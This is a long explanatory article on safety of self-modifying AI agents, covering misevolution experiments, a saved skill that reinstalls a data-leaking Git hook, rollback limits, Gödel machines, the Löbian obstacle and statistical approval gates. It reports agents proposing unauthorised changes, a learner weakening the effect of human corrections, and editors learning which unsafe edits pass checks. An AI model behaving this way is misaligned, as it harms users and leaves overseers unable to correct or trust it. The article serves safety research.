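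The testbed is small and favourable to the remedies. The editors never improve, the founder is correct from the start (except in the test where the new requirement broke it), people write the permission rules, and the tests give correct results within the conditions they cover. Zhang and colleagues also tried existing airline and retail dialogue tasks. After a simulated user withdrew consent, agents proposed unauthorised changes in 63 of 672 trials before evolution and 57 after. The mechanisms are well established for permission checks of this kind, but the dialogue results don't suggest that self-modification generally makes agents less careful about permission.

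### Agents that drift as they learn

In the permission experiment, researchers changed the rules and editors had instructions to optimise. An agent may also become less safe when the rules stay the same, just by learning from its own work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) called this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve* and tested for it in weights, memory, tools and workflow.

In one memory test, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software problems and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with those strategies in its prompt. In the workflow test, an automatic search rearranged another agent's workflow over 20 rounds to improve its score on programming problems. The resulting workflow produced three answers and combined them in a final step. It looked innocuous, but the final step could favour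 the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request might be the most harmful. The last column below gives the results after the researchers added a sentence to the prompt. For the memory test, the sentence told the agent to treat its memories as reference only. For the workflow test, it was a safety reminder in the final step's prompt.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the added sentence |
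|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The model's weights stayed the same in both tests, so a safety evaluation of the model alone would have found nothing new. The drops are large enough to matter, but the "before" agent had no strategies in its prompt, so the added prompt length might explain part of the change in the memory test.

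Safety can change suddenly as well as gradually. When Shao and colleagues let models train on their own data for 200 steps and measured safety every ten, it declined gradually. But the safety of a customer-service agent that learned from memory was stable for 50 rounds and then collapsed at round 60. Between those two measurements, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. This was one simulated history with ten test questions per measurement, so it cannot show how common such collapses are. But it shows why a fixed testing schedule may fail, since the good result at round 50 did not predict the collapse at round 60.

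A later round of safety training only partly corrected the drift, raising one self-trained model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below where it had begun. Wang and colleagues worry about a more general loss of correctability, in which a learner rewrites its update rule so that human corrections have less and less effect while task performance stays high. Such a learner would pass the same behavioural tests throughout, so they propose that examiners also test whether a fixed amount of correction still changes the system. Their evidence for the danger is still limited to the small synthetic study.

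### Tracing harm to a saved skill

A fall in safety after learning doesn't show which lesson caused it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does more to isolate the cause, using agents that save procedures, called skills, for later use. Each episode had 21 tasks: nine malicious, nine related but harmless, and three more harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers wiped files and conversation after every task and kept only the skill library. They also checked that an agent without the saved skills handled the harmless tasks safely, so later harm on those tasks was evidence that the library was the cause.

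In one example, a user asks a coding agent to add a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves work. This hook sends local settings files to an outside address. The agent records it as part of the standard project setup. Much later, someone asks only for the standard hooks, and the agent installs the leaking hook again.

Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods over 25 episodes. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. But an attacker wrote nine tasks in every episode, and all the agents used the same underlying model. The experiment is good evidence that harm persists once it enters the skill library, but we can infer little from it about how often that happens.

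Their countermeasure, SafeEvolve, inspects a skill when the agent saves it and again when a later task retrieves it. It can delete or narrow unsafe steps but never adds steps. In tests on one of the agents, it reduced the rate of harm in new sessions from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent. A skill that was suitable when the agent saved it may not suit a later task, so checking again at retrieval makes sense, as did testing the running program in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

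*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without an attacker. It gave a simulated personal assistant 48 sequences of ordinary tasks and compared each learning agent with a copy that could not learn. The learning agents completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison, but they also committed safety failures that their copies avoided. For instance, an agent might learn from feedback to give fuller answers and later disclose access details to someone who didn't need them.

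This shows that harmless work can produce harmful habits. It does not give a failure rate for everyday use, because the researchers' program rewrote tasks up to five times to find cases where the learner failed and its copy did not. The same search partly explains why the copies did not fail. Some risk assessments have nonetheless begun to include such comparisons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests models with and without memory misevolution and treats the result as a measure of risk from uncontrolled AI research and development.

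### What rollback cannot undo

The usual safeguard against a bad change is rollback, which means restoring an earlier version. It works well for a scaffold edit that has had no effects outside the scaffold. But an agent may have used a faulty tool to write new skills, memories and caches, and restoring the tool leaves these in place. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that recovery has to cover everything the agent derived from the bad version as well as the code itself. If other teams have copied a faulty skill from a shared library, someone must also find those teams, withdraw the skill and investigate what their agents did with it.

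Other effects cannot be undone by software. Restoring the old Git hook does not retrieve the passwords that the new one sent out. Correcting a faulty rule for processing benefit claims does not by itself pay the people whose claims it rejected.

Robots add a further difficulty. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* explains that practice changes the conditions in which a robot practices: grippers wear, calibration drifts and objects move. A restored controller is the same program that passed the old tests, but the gripper it operates has changed. Those tests no longer cover it, so its operators have to test it again before it goes back to work.

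## What a system can prove about its successor

People wrote the tests in the permission experiment and set the rules for applying them. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine relies instead on proofs it finds on its own, so it depends heavily on the second assumption, that a judge can reason reliably about a system at least as capable as itself.

### How the Gödel machine justifies a rewrite

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts. One part deals with the environment, using any ordinary learning method. The other part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe:

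- how each hardware instruction changes the state of the machine;
- how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs;
- the program's own initial code;
- a utility function u, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life, which also counts the cost of computation.

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs print their own source code.

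The searcher writes a candidate replacement and tries to prove that, at some time t,

u(switch to the replacement at t) > u(keep running the current program at t).

Once it has a proof, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite almost everything, including the searcher. The searcher can extend a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so it cannot add an invalid step. It doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the brief time it takes to install the faster version.

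The right-hand side of the inequality covers everything the current program might do later, including finding a better replacement. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, a property Schmidhuber calls global optimality. The proof also accounts for later rewrites, because their effects are part of the replacement's utility.

Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but a safety engineer also needs them to be true. If one axiom falsely stated that a supplier's web address will always belong to the supplier, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful without making a logical error. The utility function, u, matters just as much, because the proof doesn't protect against harms that u leaves out.

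The machine must also skip any useful rewrite that it cannot prove is useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent formal system of the usual kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some useful rewrites may depend on such statements.

Practical systems have replaced proofs with tests partly because searching for a proof can take too long. Schmidhuber's initial method divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, giving more to shorter ones. A program of 50 binary instructions gets 1/2⁵⁰ of the time, or about one part in 10¹⁵. Even if that program needs only 1,000 steps to write its proof, the machine must run for about 10¹⁸ steps, which takes over 30 years at a billion steps a second. The machine may later find a faster search method, but it must prove that method's value before using it.

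The other reason is that nobody can write the necessary axioms. A proof that a new editing tool will help a coding agent would need axioms that describe how a language model with billions of weights responds to the tool and which problems users will bring. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore runs the edited agent on a benchmark instead.

### Why no checker can decide every program

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have the property and others lack it. A behavioural property depends on what a program computes and not on how its code is written. No checker can therefore read any program and always report correctly whether its behaviour is safe.

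The proof shows that such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Suppose that a checker C could always tell whether a program will ever write outside its project folder. Take any program A and input w, and build a new program B that does the following:

1. B simulates A on w, without access to any real files.
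2. If the simulation finishes, B writes a file outside the folder.

B breaks the rule exactly when A finishes on w, so we could use the checker C's verdict on B to determine whether A finishes. Turing showed that no program can determine this for every A and w, so C cannot exist. The same argument works for other behavioural properties, with a different action in step 2.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle an examiner could check every state. That doesn't help much in practice, because a memory of just 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

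The standard reply is that developers don't need a correct answer for every program. They can use a sound verifier, which never accepts a system that breaks the stated property but may reject some that satisfy it. For example, a verifier could accept only programs that send every file write through one fixed function that checks the path. It would reject B without working out whether A finishes. It would also reject some harmless programs, but their developers could rewrite them to use the function. Programmers already work this way with type checkers, which reject some programs that would have run correctly. Because Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, it doesn't prevent developers from building successors that are easy to prove safe.

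Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, demonstrates this on a system that modifies its own interpreter, the program that determines how other programs run. Each change must come with a proof, written in the proof language Lean, that programs which already had a meaning will keep it. For example, the expression (2 3 4) had no valid meaning at first, because 2 is not a function. The proof check accepts a change that makes the expression mean multiplication, so that it gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6, so the change cannot have a valid proof.

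A language model can propose both the change and its proof, since only the checker has to be trustworthy. This convincingly answers the claim that nothing can be proved about a system that modifies itself. But Amin's example has an exact specification, and nobody has an equally exact definition of harmlessness for a coding agent.

### The claim that general AI is unverifiable

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from Rice's theorem. It argues that generality and lasting, verifiable safety are in structural conflict, which better engineering cannot resolve. Much of the mathematics is well established, and the weak points are mostly in the steps from the theorems to the conclusions.

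The central new theorem concerns a rule Φ that turns each program x into a successor Φ(x). If Φ meets certain conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. The most important conditions are that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never answers anything is unsafe and has an unsafe successor. The theorem follows from Rice's theorem, and the proof is correct.

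Gumbau Mezquita then infers that no algorithm can tell whether the successor will be safe even when x is known to be safe. The paper's own example contradicts this. In it, a "safe" program is one that gives an answer for every input, and the rule removes the answer for every input except 0. No successor is safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The theorem holds in this example only because it is hard to tell whether the current program is safe, but the inference is about cases where that is already known.

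The paper is also wrong to infer that lasting certification is possible only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing. In a small counterexample with the same definition of safety, the rule produces a successor by adding 1 to each of a program's answers. If a program answers 0, or nothing, to the input 0, however, its successor never answers anything. This rule meets all the theorem's conditions. A program that answers 1 to every input has successors that answer 2, then 3, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, yet a short proof by induction shows that every version answers every input.

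Other results in the paper are correct as mathematics but have less effect on engineering than it suggests:

| Result | Conclusion for engineering | What the conclusion overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm can list every statement that holds in all finite structures | Restricting an AI to finite hardware does not make it verifiable | Developers can certify one configuration at a time, which is decidable but may be very expensive |
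| No algorithm can decide in general whether a self-modifying supervisor will stay correct | Adding AI supervisors never closes the gap | A supervisor can stay fixed, and a small checker can check the proofs of a much stronger prover |
| For any fixed schedule of finite tests, some sequence of unsafe programs passes every test | Every practical scheme of verification has a blind spot | The result covers checkers that only observe behaviour, and not those that read code or proofs |

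The result about tests is still a useful warning. Its proof constructs programs that behave well on the scheduled test inputs and badly everywhere else, and developers who tune a system to a known benchmark could end up with something similar. But the result depends on the tests being known in advance, since a single unannounced test would expose the programs in the proof.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that developers can escape the theorem about successors by restricting which changes a system may make, though this sacrifices some self-improvement. Requiring a proof before each action also keeps checking fast, but it blocks safe actions whose proofs are too long. This position is close to the standard reply, and the remaining disagreement is largely about the word "general". The paper uses it only for systems with unrestricted self-modification, so a system that accepts only provable changes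 does not count as general, however many tasks it can do. The paper supports only a narrower claim, that no checker can be sound, complete and fast for all programs. An engineer who wants soundness therefore has to give up completeness or speed.

### The Löbian obstacle

Amin's gate can rely on a fixed, trusted proof checker. A Gödel machine may replace its checker too, so it needs to prove that a successor is safe when that successor will act on its own proofs. A sound verifier alone doesn't solve this problem. The argument that the machine cannot give such a proof in general has five premises.

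1. The parent acts only on proof. It takes an action a only if its theory T, a set of axioms and rules of inference, proves Safe(a). Here Safe(a) might mean that a writes nothing outside the project folder.
2. The successor follows the same rule with the same theory, but finds proofs faster.
3. The parent cannot work out in advance which actions the successor will take. It therefore has to prove a general statement, that every action b the successor takes is safe.
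4. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that if the successor takes b, then T proves Safe(b).
5. To finish, the parent must get from "T proves Safe(b)" to "Safe(b)" for every b, and it has to do this within T.

Let □P stand for the statement "T proves P", and let ⊢ mean "proves". General approval then requires

T ⊢ □P → P

for every statement P that the successor might rely on. In words, T must prove that whatever it proves is true. *AI reflection problem*, a forum post, presents this as the natural way for an AI to express confidence in its own proofs. It sounds harmless, since anyone who trusts a theory believes this about it.

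Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a theory T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P" only for statements P that it already proves. In symbols, if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P, where □P means "P is provable in T". The theorem applies to any theory with the usual kind of axioms and enough arithmetic to prove facts about its own proofs. Löb's proof uses a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "□L → P", or roughly "if this sentence is provable, then P".

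1. If T proves L, then T also proves □L → P, because the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves L, then T can verify that proof, so T proves □L as well.
3. Combining these two results gives a proof of P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □P.
4. Together with □P → P, this gives □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
6. T can verify its proof of L, so it proves □L, and step 4 then gives P.

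If T proves that its own proofs of Safe(b) are correct, it therefore proves Safe(b) for every b, including an action that deletes the path check. The parent can approve its successor only by using a theory that proves every action safe.

When P is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, □P → P means "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, this amounts to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this claim, it also proves 0 = 1. Every statement follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, so an agent using T could then prove that any action is safe and also that it is unsafe. Applied to this case, Löb's theorem gives a form of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

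A consistent T therefore cannot justify the general approval that the parent needs. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. It affects a Gödel machine whenever the value of a rewrite depends on proofs that the successor has yet to find. A rewrite that only speeds up a subroutine might not depend on such proofs, in which case the machine can still approve it.

The obstacle arises when the parent must approve all of the successor's actions at once. If the successor hands over its proof of Safe(b) before it acts, the parent can check the proof and so prove Safe(b) itself. *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) describes the same gap in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that some method produces a valid proof of F(n) for every number n, where F(n) might state that there are twin primes greater than n. Peano arithmetic then proves F(1), F(2) and every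 other case, but it may still fail to prove "F(n) for all n", because that step again requires moving from "provable" to "true".

A system that keeps a fixed checker and submits every action to it therefore avoids the obstacle, but each successor remains tied to the old checker and its theory, even if it could reason in a stronger one. Unlike the parent, people who approve a successor may have good reasons outside T to believe that T is sound.

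### Ways around the obstacle

The theory of Vingean reflection deals with the third premise, that the parent cannot predict the successor's actions in detail. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, use the term, after the writer Vernor Vinge, for reasoning about a successor more intelligent than the reasoner. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers could not predict its moves but understood how it searched for them and could reasonably believe that it was trying to win. In formal work, the parent may therefore prove statements about every action the successor might take, but may not rely on a list of the actions it will take.

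Fallenstein and Soares argue that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, doesn't account for this limit. They instead study agents that use proofs. This gives a precise account of abstract reasoning about a successor, but these agents are quite unlike the ones people build.

An agent design tiles if an agent of that design can approve a successor of the same design, and so on indefinitely, like identical tiles covering a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes trust between agents that share the same axioms as the ability to prove that the later agents' conclusions will be true. Löb's theorem blocks the most direct way to establish this trust, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explain in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), so every response has to weaken something.

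In a descending chain of theories, each successor reasons in a weaker theory than its parent instead of the same one. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ adds, for every statement P, the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P". T₂ adds the same kind of axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that reasons in T₂, which can approve one that reasons in T₁. This avoids circularity, but an agent that reaches T₀ can approve no further successors in this way. An agent that started at T₁₀₀₀ could have a thousand generations of successors. That might be enough for new model releases, but an agent that edited itself every ten minutes would reach T₀ in about a week.

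Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows why it is dangerous to remove the countdown and let every agent trust all its successors. Suppose an agent has to make sure someone eventually presses a button, and it presses the button today unless it can prove that a successor will press it later. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it after that. If today's agent trusts such proofs, it concludes that someone will press the button in either case, so it leaves the button alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it. In a finite chain, the last agent has no successor to trust and must press the button itself.

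Parametric polymorphism, a method due to Benja Fallenstein, replaces the countdown with an unspecified number, κ. Each agent proves its results in terms of κ and trusts its successor's results in terms of κ − 1. No agent learns the value of κ, so all of them can use the same theory. *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a forum discussion, states that such an agent can always tile and that the theory can prove this. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it holds relative to κ and does not establish outright that every successor's conclusions are true.

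Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related principle, of the form "if P is provable, then P", in HOL4, a program for machine-checked proofs. They constructed a model of HOL4's logic inside that logic and proved that everything provable is true in the model. The logic can't prove on its own that such a model exists, so they had to assume it, using an axiom about very large infinite sets. The resulting trust is backed by a machine-checked proof, but it depends on the axiom, which the system still can't prove.

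Probabilistic reflection gives up certainty. Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction. If the true value of P(φ), the probability of a statement φ, lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does. A sentence G that means "P(G) is less than 1" shows how this avoids the usual paradox:

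1. If P(G) were less than 1, the system would be certain of that fact, which is just what G states. P(G) would then be 1, a contradiction.
2. So P(G) is 1, and G is false.
3. The system is nonetheless certain of G. It believes that P(G) is below 1, but closer to 1 than any fraction it can name.

Its error about itself is therefore smaller than any positive fraction, but the proof only shows that suitable probabilities exist, not how to calculate them.

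Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, comes with an algorithm. It treats probabilities as market prices for mathematical statements and sets them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. A system that meets this condition learns to trust its own future probabilities. But the results hold in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. It also produces beliefs but no rule for choosing actions. Later work on tiling listed on LessWrong includes the post "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

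*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an online draft, considers agents that maximize expected utility but do not know exactly what their later versions will choose. Such an agent can conclude only that no self-modification is better than keeping its present design by more than the error in its knowledge of those choices. This margin is permanent unless the agent learns to reduce the error towards zero.

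### Whether evidence is enough

The most practical objection to this research is that real developers do not act only on proofs. They approve a new version because it passed its tests, resembles earlier versions that worked, and can run under supervision at first. An AI system could do much the same by changing a copy of itself and comparing the copy with the original in a sandbox. None of this requires a theory that proves its own soundness. A developer can be 99.9 per cent confident in a proof checker because of its good record without contradicting Löb's theorem.

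In the abstract printed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They defend proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, and hope the work will lead to insights that apply to more realistic agents.

A stronger reply is that a system replacing its method of weighing evidence has to assess the new method with the old one, and both may miss the same errors. For instance, if the old method does not check whether a stored permission is still valid, a comparison in the sandbox may favour a successor with the same fault. No theorem rules out trusting evidence in this way, but there is no general guarantee that the trust is justified.

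The objection largely succeeds for present systems, because people or fixed programs outside the agent decide which changes to accept, and they do not need the agent to prove that its own reasoning is sound. The reply matters more if a system can change the part that approves changes, or if it makes so many changes that even a small error rate is too high.

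## How errors add up when thousands of changes are approved

Suppose a coding agent keeps proposing edits to its own code. Five per cent of the proposals are unsafe, and the gate wrongly accepts 2 per cent of those. Each proposal then has a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.05 × 0.02) of putting an unsafe edit into use. The chance of at least one such edit in n proposals is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which comes to about 10 per cent for 100 proposals and 63 per cent for 1,000. A company that releases four versions a year takes 25 years to make 100 changes, but an agent that edits itself may need only weeks.

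The formula assumes that the gate's misses are independent, but a gate tends to miss the same kind of fault repeatedly. In an extreme case, the gate has a 2 per cent chance of missing every unsafe edit and otherwise catches them all. The chance that any unsafe edit gets through in 1,000 proposals then falls from 63 to about 2 per cent, but if one gets through, about 50 do. Correlation therefore makes a first failure less likely but much worse, while the average stays at one unsafe edit. Misses can also become more frequent, because an editor may learn from rejections which edits pass. If the miss rate rises from 2 to 10 per cent, the chance that an unsafe edit gets through in the first 100 proposals is 39 per cent.

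It is not always clear what counts as one change. According to *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), a single update can alter several parts of a scaffold, and treating it as one unit hides which lasting changes matter for safety. An agent can reduce the number of changes counted by bundling twenty edits into one proposal, but this doesn't necessarily make them less risky.

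If the error rate stays constant, however small, an unsafe edit will almost certainly get through eventually. To keep the total risk within a limit, the approval gate has to become stricter over time, which also makes it more likely to reject good changes.

### Can a system stay safe and keep improving?

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, sets out this conflict mathematically. Two rates describe the gate at step n. The false acceptance rate, δₙ, is the chance that it accepts a change if the change is unsafe (2 per cent in the example above). The true positive rate, TPRₙ, is the chance that it accepts a change if the change is safe. Scrivens asks for a gate that meets two conditions:

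- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, which keeps the total risk bounded;
- TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite, which rules out a gate that stays safe by eventually rejecting everything.

The main theorem concerns gates that classify changes using some set of measurements, such as test scores, when safe and unsafe changes can produce the same measurements. For such a gate,

TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where β is between 0 and 1, and C depends on how different the two kinds of change look. The proof has four steps.

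1. Take all the measurements that the gate accepts. The share of unsafe changes that produce them is δ, and the share of safe changes that produce them is TPR.
2. Calculate TPR by starting from the unsafe changes and weighting each measurement by how much more often safe changes produce it.
3. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals, shows that the answer is at most the product of two factors. One depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every gate, and this is C. The other is δ^β.
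4. Suppose δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p, with p greater than 1, so that the total risk is finite. TPRₙ must then shrink at least as fast as 1/n^(pβ). If the two kinds of change do not look too different, β can be close enough to 1 to make pβ greater than 1, and the TPRs also have a finite sum.

A gate that almost never accepts an unsafe change will almost never accept a safe one that looks the same. Scrivens acknowledges that the bound for a single step is standard, and presents its use on an endless series of changes as new.

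Step 4 fails when the risk falls very slowly. For example, if δₙ is 1/(n ln² n), starting from n = 2, the sum of the δₙ is finite but the sum of the δₙ^β is infinite. The best possible classifier can then meet both conditions in principle.

### Eighty-seven changes in a million

Scrivens also derives a ceiling for any fixed number of steps, which covers the slow schedules too. The best policy is to divide the risk budget equally between the steps. The worked example has a million steps and a total budget of 1, so at each step the gate may accept an unsafe change with a probability of one in a million. The measurements follow two bell curves of equal width, one for safe changes and one for unsafe changes, with centres one standard deviation apart.

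To stay within its budget, the gate needs a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the centre of the unsafe curve, which is 3.75 above the centre of the safe curve. Even if all million proposals were safe, only about 87 would score high enough to be accepted. With 10,000 proposals, all safe, the gate would accept about 33, so a hundredfold increase in proposals less than triples the number accepted.

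The 87 are safe changes, but not necessarily all improvements. The budget of 1 is the expected number of unsafe acceptances if every proposal were unsafe. If 5 per cent of proposals are unsafe, the expected number is 0.05, which is a strict standard for a million changes.

### Accepting only what lies near a safe version

The proposed escape is a gate that measures how far a change moves the system's parameters from a version already known to be safe. Suppose a robot controller clears every obstacle by at least a margin m. Suppose also that moving its parameters by a distance d shifts the robot's path by at most L × d, where L is called a Lipschitz constant. Every controller within a distance

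r = m / L

of the original then still clears the obstacles. A gate that accepts only changes inside this ball has a false acceptance rate of zero, and it still accepts some safe changes. It is also fast. In Scrivens's *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), a companion paper, one distance check took 0.01 milliseconds, against 410 for simulating the robot.

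Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The experiment added 147,456 adjustable parameters and froze the original ones. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice the value measured after fine-tuning. All 50 random changes inside the ball met this standard, and the gate's true positive rate was about 35 per cent.

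The result is weaker than it sounds because it relies on an estimate of L rather than a proof. Scrivens probed the model in 100 random directions and multiplied the steepest change by five. Random probes can miss the worst direction in a space of 147,456 dimensions, and an optimiser might find it. Fifty trials without a violation are also compatible with a violation rate of up to about 6 per cent. The standard was also easy to meet, since 92 of 100 changes outside the ball met it too.

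Scrivens reports analytic bounds for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters. There is a formula for language models, but it gives very small balls, with room for 3.5 typical fine-tuning steps for GPT-2 and 2.3 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### What the theorem leaves open

Scrivens concludes that safety gates should use verification rather than classification. But the ball verifier is itself a yes-or-no rule based on one measurement, the distance from a safe version. The theorem does not apply to it because only safe changes have a distance below r, so the overlap that the theorem assumes does not exist there. Whether the theorem applies to a gate therefore depends on whether the gate has decisive information, whatever method it uses.

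In experiments meant to confirm the theorem, Scrivens tested 18 classifiers on a controller with 240 parameters. All of them let through too many unsafe changes or rejected nearly everything. Several received the full list of parameters. Any given list is either safe or unsafe, so safe and unsafe lists do not overlap, and the theorem does not apply to those classifiers. Their failures show that the boundary is hard to learn from 1,000 examples, but do not show that learning it is impossible.

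The ceiling of 87 also applies only if the gate cannot gather more evidence about a change. If the gate averaged 25 independent readings of the same kind, the centres of the two curves would be five standard deviations apart instead of one, and the same risk budget would allow about 600,000 acceptances in a million steps. But averaging reduces only random error. It does not help if the measurement leaves out what makes a change unsafe, as when no task moves a folder halfway through.

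Scrivens compares the classifier's 87 acceptances with about 500,000 for the verifier, but the changes differ in size. On the 240-parameter controller, the verifier accepted practically no random changes of the usual size, and accepted about half only once they were about a thirtieth as large. A system that makes only tiny changes near a safe version, well away from any danger, may hardly need a gate.

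Scrivens chains balls together so that the system can change further. When the system reaches the edge of one ball, examiners verify its new version and draw another ball around it. This answers the objection that the verifier keeps a system near its starting point, but each ball needs a full safety check. On a simulated robot arm with obstacles, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten balls, and performance stopped improving after the sixth. In one of five runs, the gate accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks. A sound verifier would accept none, so the estimated Lipschitz constant was probably too low.

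The guarantee also covers only what the specification defines as safe. GPT-2's perplexity limit had nothing to do with harm. In a larger test, Scrivens fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters and checked it with 10 adversarial prompts, which it always passed. With a stricter set of 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 checks failed and the final model counted as unsafe. The gate accepted about as many steps as before, which Scrivens takes as evidence that the mechanism works with any definition of safety. It is at least as good evidence that a ball is only as reliable as the test of its centre. If each prompt is scored only as a pass or a fail, the total score changes in jumps and therefore has no Lipschitz constant.

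Both papers are preprints by a single author. The bound is valid, and it is a good reason to be cautious about gates with a fixed amount of ambiguous evidence. The experiments don't sufficiently support the broader claim.

### Spending a fixed error budget

Statisticians also limit total error by dividing a fixed allowance for error across a series of tests. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, apply this method to self-modification, replacing Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test. Unlike Scrivens, they define an error as accepting a change that does not improve a chosen score.

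With a total budget of 5 per cent, the gate runs its k-th test at an error level of

αₖ = 0.05 / (k(k + 1)).

This gives 2.5 per cent for the first test, 0.83 for the second and 0.045 for the tenth. The levels never add up to more than 5 per cent, however many tests follow. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the gate has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever accepting a change that fails to improve the score. This limit holds even when errors are correlated, unlike the formula at the start of this section. But each test must be valid given everything that came before it, and even a failed test uses up its share of the 5 per cent.

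Stricter tests need more evidence, but the amount grows slowly. Wu and colleagues give a formula for one simple test, from which one can calculate how many tasks ensure a 90 per cent chance of accepting a change that raises the score by 5 points. The first test needs about 9,500 tasks, the thousandth about 25,000, and the millionth about 40,000. A change that raises the score by only 1 point needs 25 times as many tasks.

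Wu and colleagues prove a limit similar to Scrivens's ceiling, though they do not cite that work. If no single test can provide more than a fixed strength of evidence, a gate that uses up a finite risk budget in this way will eventually stop accepting changes. They add that not every safe system has to stop improving, because a gate may be able to gather more evidence as it goes. On either account, continued improvement under a fixed risk limit requires increasingly strong evidence for each new change.

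The experiments do not yet show much practical benefit from a shared budget. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals, some helpful, some useless and some harmful. They compared the shared budget with a simpler rule that tests every change at the 5 per cent level:

| Per run | 5 per cent for each test | 5 per cent in total |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting any useless or harmful change | 3.95% | 0.15% |
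| Chance of accepting any harmful change | 0.05% | 0% |
| Helpful changes accepted | 5.36 | 5.03 |
| Observations used | 5,960 | 7,135 |

Nearly all of the reduction comes from changes that made no difference. When the largest available gains were smaller, the shared budget cut the number of helpful changes accepted per run from 1.30 to 0.32. The shared budget's main advantage is that its guarantee does not expire, but forty proposals are too few to show this.

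The guarantee also concerns an average score, so an edit that helps the system solve more tasks but very occasionally makes it delete a user's files could pass. Wu and colleagues say that their result does not bound catastrophic losses. To limit unsafe changes, examiners would have to choose a score that measures safety.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adapts such budgets to agents. It builds on the same gate and uses tests that remain valid however often the system checks the results. Sengupta conjectures that the guarantees still hold when an agent generates the data used to judge it, but leaves this unproven. Sengupta also left the gate for scaffold edits out of the live coding runs because it was too slow.

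### Small losses that pass every time

If a gate's rule tolerates small losses, it may accept a series of changes that each make the system slightly worse. Wei and colleagues show that the total loss on an old kind of task can be as large as the sum of the losses allowed at each step. An agent that is allowed to lose 0.1 percentage points at each of 100 updates could lose 10 points without failing a check. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep, and Wu and colleagues credit Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon with studying it in 2021 for prediction software that hospitals update.

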